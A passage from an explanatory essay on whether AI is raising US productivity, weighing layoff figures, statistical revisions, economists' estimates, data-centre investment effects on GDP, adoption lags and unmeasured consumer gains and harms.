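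The announced layoffs could easily be too small to show up in the national figures. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 cuts, about 0.13% of the roughly 160 million people who work in the United States. Even if AI did all the work of the people laid off, output per worker would be only about 0.13% higher after three and a half years. The bureau's revision in December changed the annual growth rate by more than twice that amount.

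Firms would have to replace about 1.6 million people without losing any output to add one percentage point to a year's growth. The Oxford test is therefore good evidence that replacement on that scale had not happened by early 2026. It can't show whether the firms that replaced people gained by doing so.

### How much of the growth is due to AI?

Economists disagree about whether these savings add up to economic growth, and some have changed their minds. Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in early 2026 that AI's effect had become visible in the national data. The government had just cut its estimate of job growth by about 403,000, so fewer people had produced the country's output than previously estimated. Jason Furman, who had doubted that AI was affecting the figures, came to agree with Brynjolfsson in March, and so did Imas.

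Furman pointed out that productivity was 2.2% above the level that the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in January 2020, before the pandemic. It had grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, the second-best period since 1973. He also cited growth of 2.8% over the latest year, the figure that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published on March 5 and later lowered to 2.5%. The cut of 403,000 jobs is small compared with total employment, so by itself it raises output per worker by only about 0.25%.

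The timing of the recent rise in US productivity growth makes it hard to give AI most of the credit. Batten reports in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* that growth sped up at the beginning of 2023 and averaged 2.7% a year from then to the third quarter of 2025. ChatGPT was a few months old when the acceleration began, and few firms had reorganised any work around it. AI may have become more important later, as other causes faded, but total growth alone can't show this.

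Surveys of firms give a rough idea of how much AI contributes to productivity growth. Firms in four countries reported gains to Yotzov and colleagues that average about 0.1% a year, while American finance executives' answers to Baslandze and colleagues imply 0.6% for 2025. American productivity grew by 2.1% that year, so AI would account for between about a twentieth and just over a quarter of the growth. That share includes AI that helps workers as well as AI that replaces them.

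### Building AI and using it

AI can raise a country's output before it makes any office more efficient. Gross domestic product, the usual measure of national output, includes new data centres as soon as they are built. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 a year, then employs idle workers and equipment to build $20 worth of data centres. Its output grows by 2%, even if nobody uses the data centres.

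If the country builds another $20 worth of data centres the next year, its output stays at $1,020. If it builds only $10 worth, output falls by about 1%. Construction adds to growth only while it keeps increasing. If investors lost faith in the growth story that Doctorow describes, construction could fall and reduce output. But if firms use the data centres to produce 1% more with the same staff, that gain lasts for as long as the equipment works and they can afford to run it.

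Quarterly productivity figures combine the effects of building data centres and of using AI. Construction adds to both output and hours worked, so its effect on output per hour depends on how productive construction is compared with other work. Later, the new equipment can raise output per hour without raising total factor productivity, so total factor productivity is a better guide to whether firms are using AI well.

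Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but GDP by 0.93% to 1.16%, and perhaps by as much as 1.56% if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation. The extra investment raises GDP by more than it makes people better off, because the country has to consume less to pay for it.

Jonathan Haskel, by contrast, starts from investment in software, research, data and similar assets. His central estimate, according to MS2Discovery's *AI as an innovation*, is that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. Such an estimate assumes that the investment will pay off roughly as earlier investment did, so it will be too high if firms build more computing capacity than they can use profitably.

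### Lags, unmeasured quality and new products

Optimists reply that it is too early for the gains to show in national figures. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American firms bought personal computers throughout the 1980s, but the gains appeared only in the late 1990s, after firms had also paid for new software, training and reorganisation.

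But a delay like this also counts against predictions of large gains soon. Acemoglu cites research suggesting that productivity could stay flat for at least 20 years after firms adopt digital technology, and he does not lower his own ten-year estimate to account for such a delay. The weak-link models give another reason to expect slow gains.

National statistics also leave out some of what customers gain. Imas describes research by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel on book publishing between 2022 and 2025, when the number of new books tripled. Average quality fell, but the new titles ranked 101 to 1,000 each month in each category were better than before, while the top 100 showed no improvement. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that readers' benefit beyond what they pay could eventually rise by 25% to 50%. GDP counts only what people spend on books, so it would leave out most of that gain.

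Unmeasured effects can also be harmful. Acemoglu gives the example of social media, which research suggests many users would prefer no one used. He calculates that if AI led to more products of this kind, GDP could appear to rise by 2% while people became 0.72% worse off. Replacing workers with AI can cause a similar error on a smaller scale. If a company replaces its support staff with a chatbot and customers spend an extra hour getting a refund, the company's saving can raise measured productivity, but the measure leaves out the customers' lost time.
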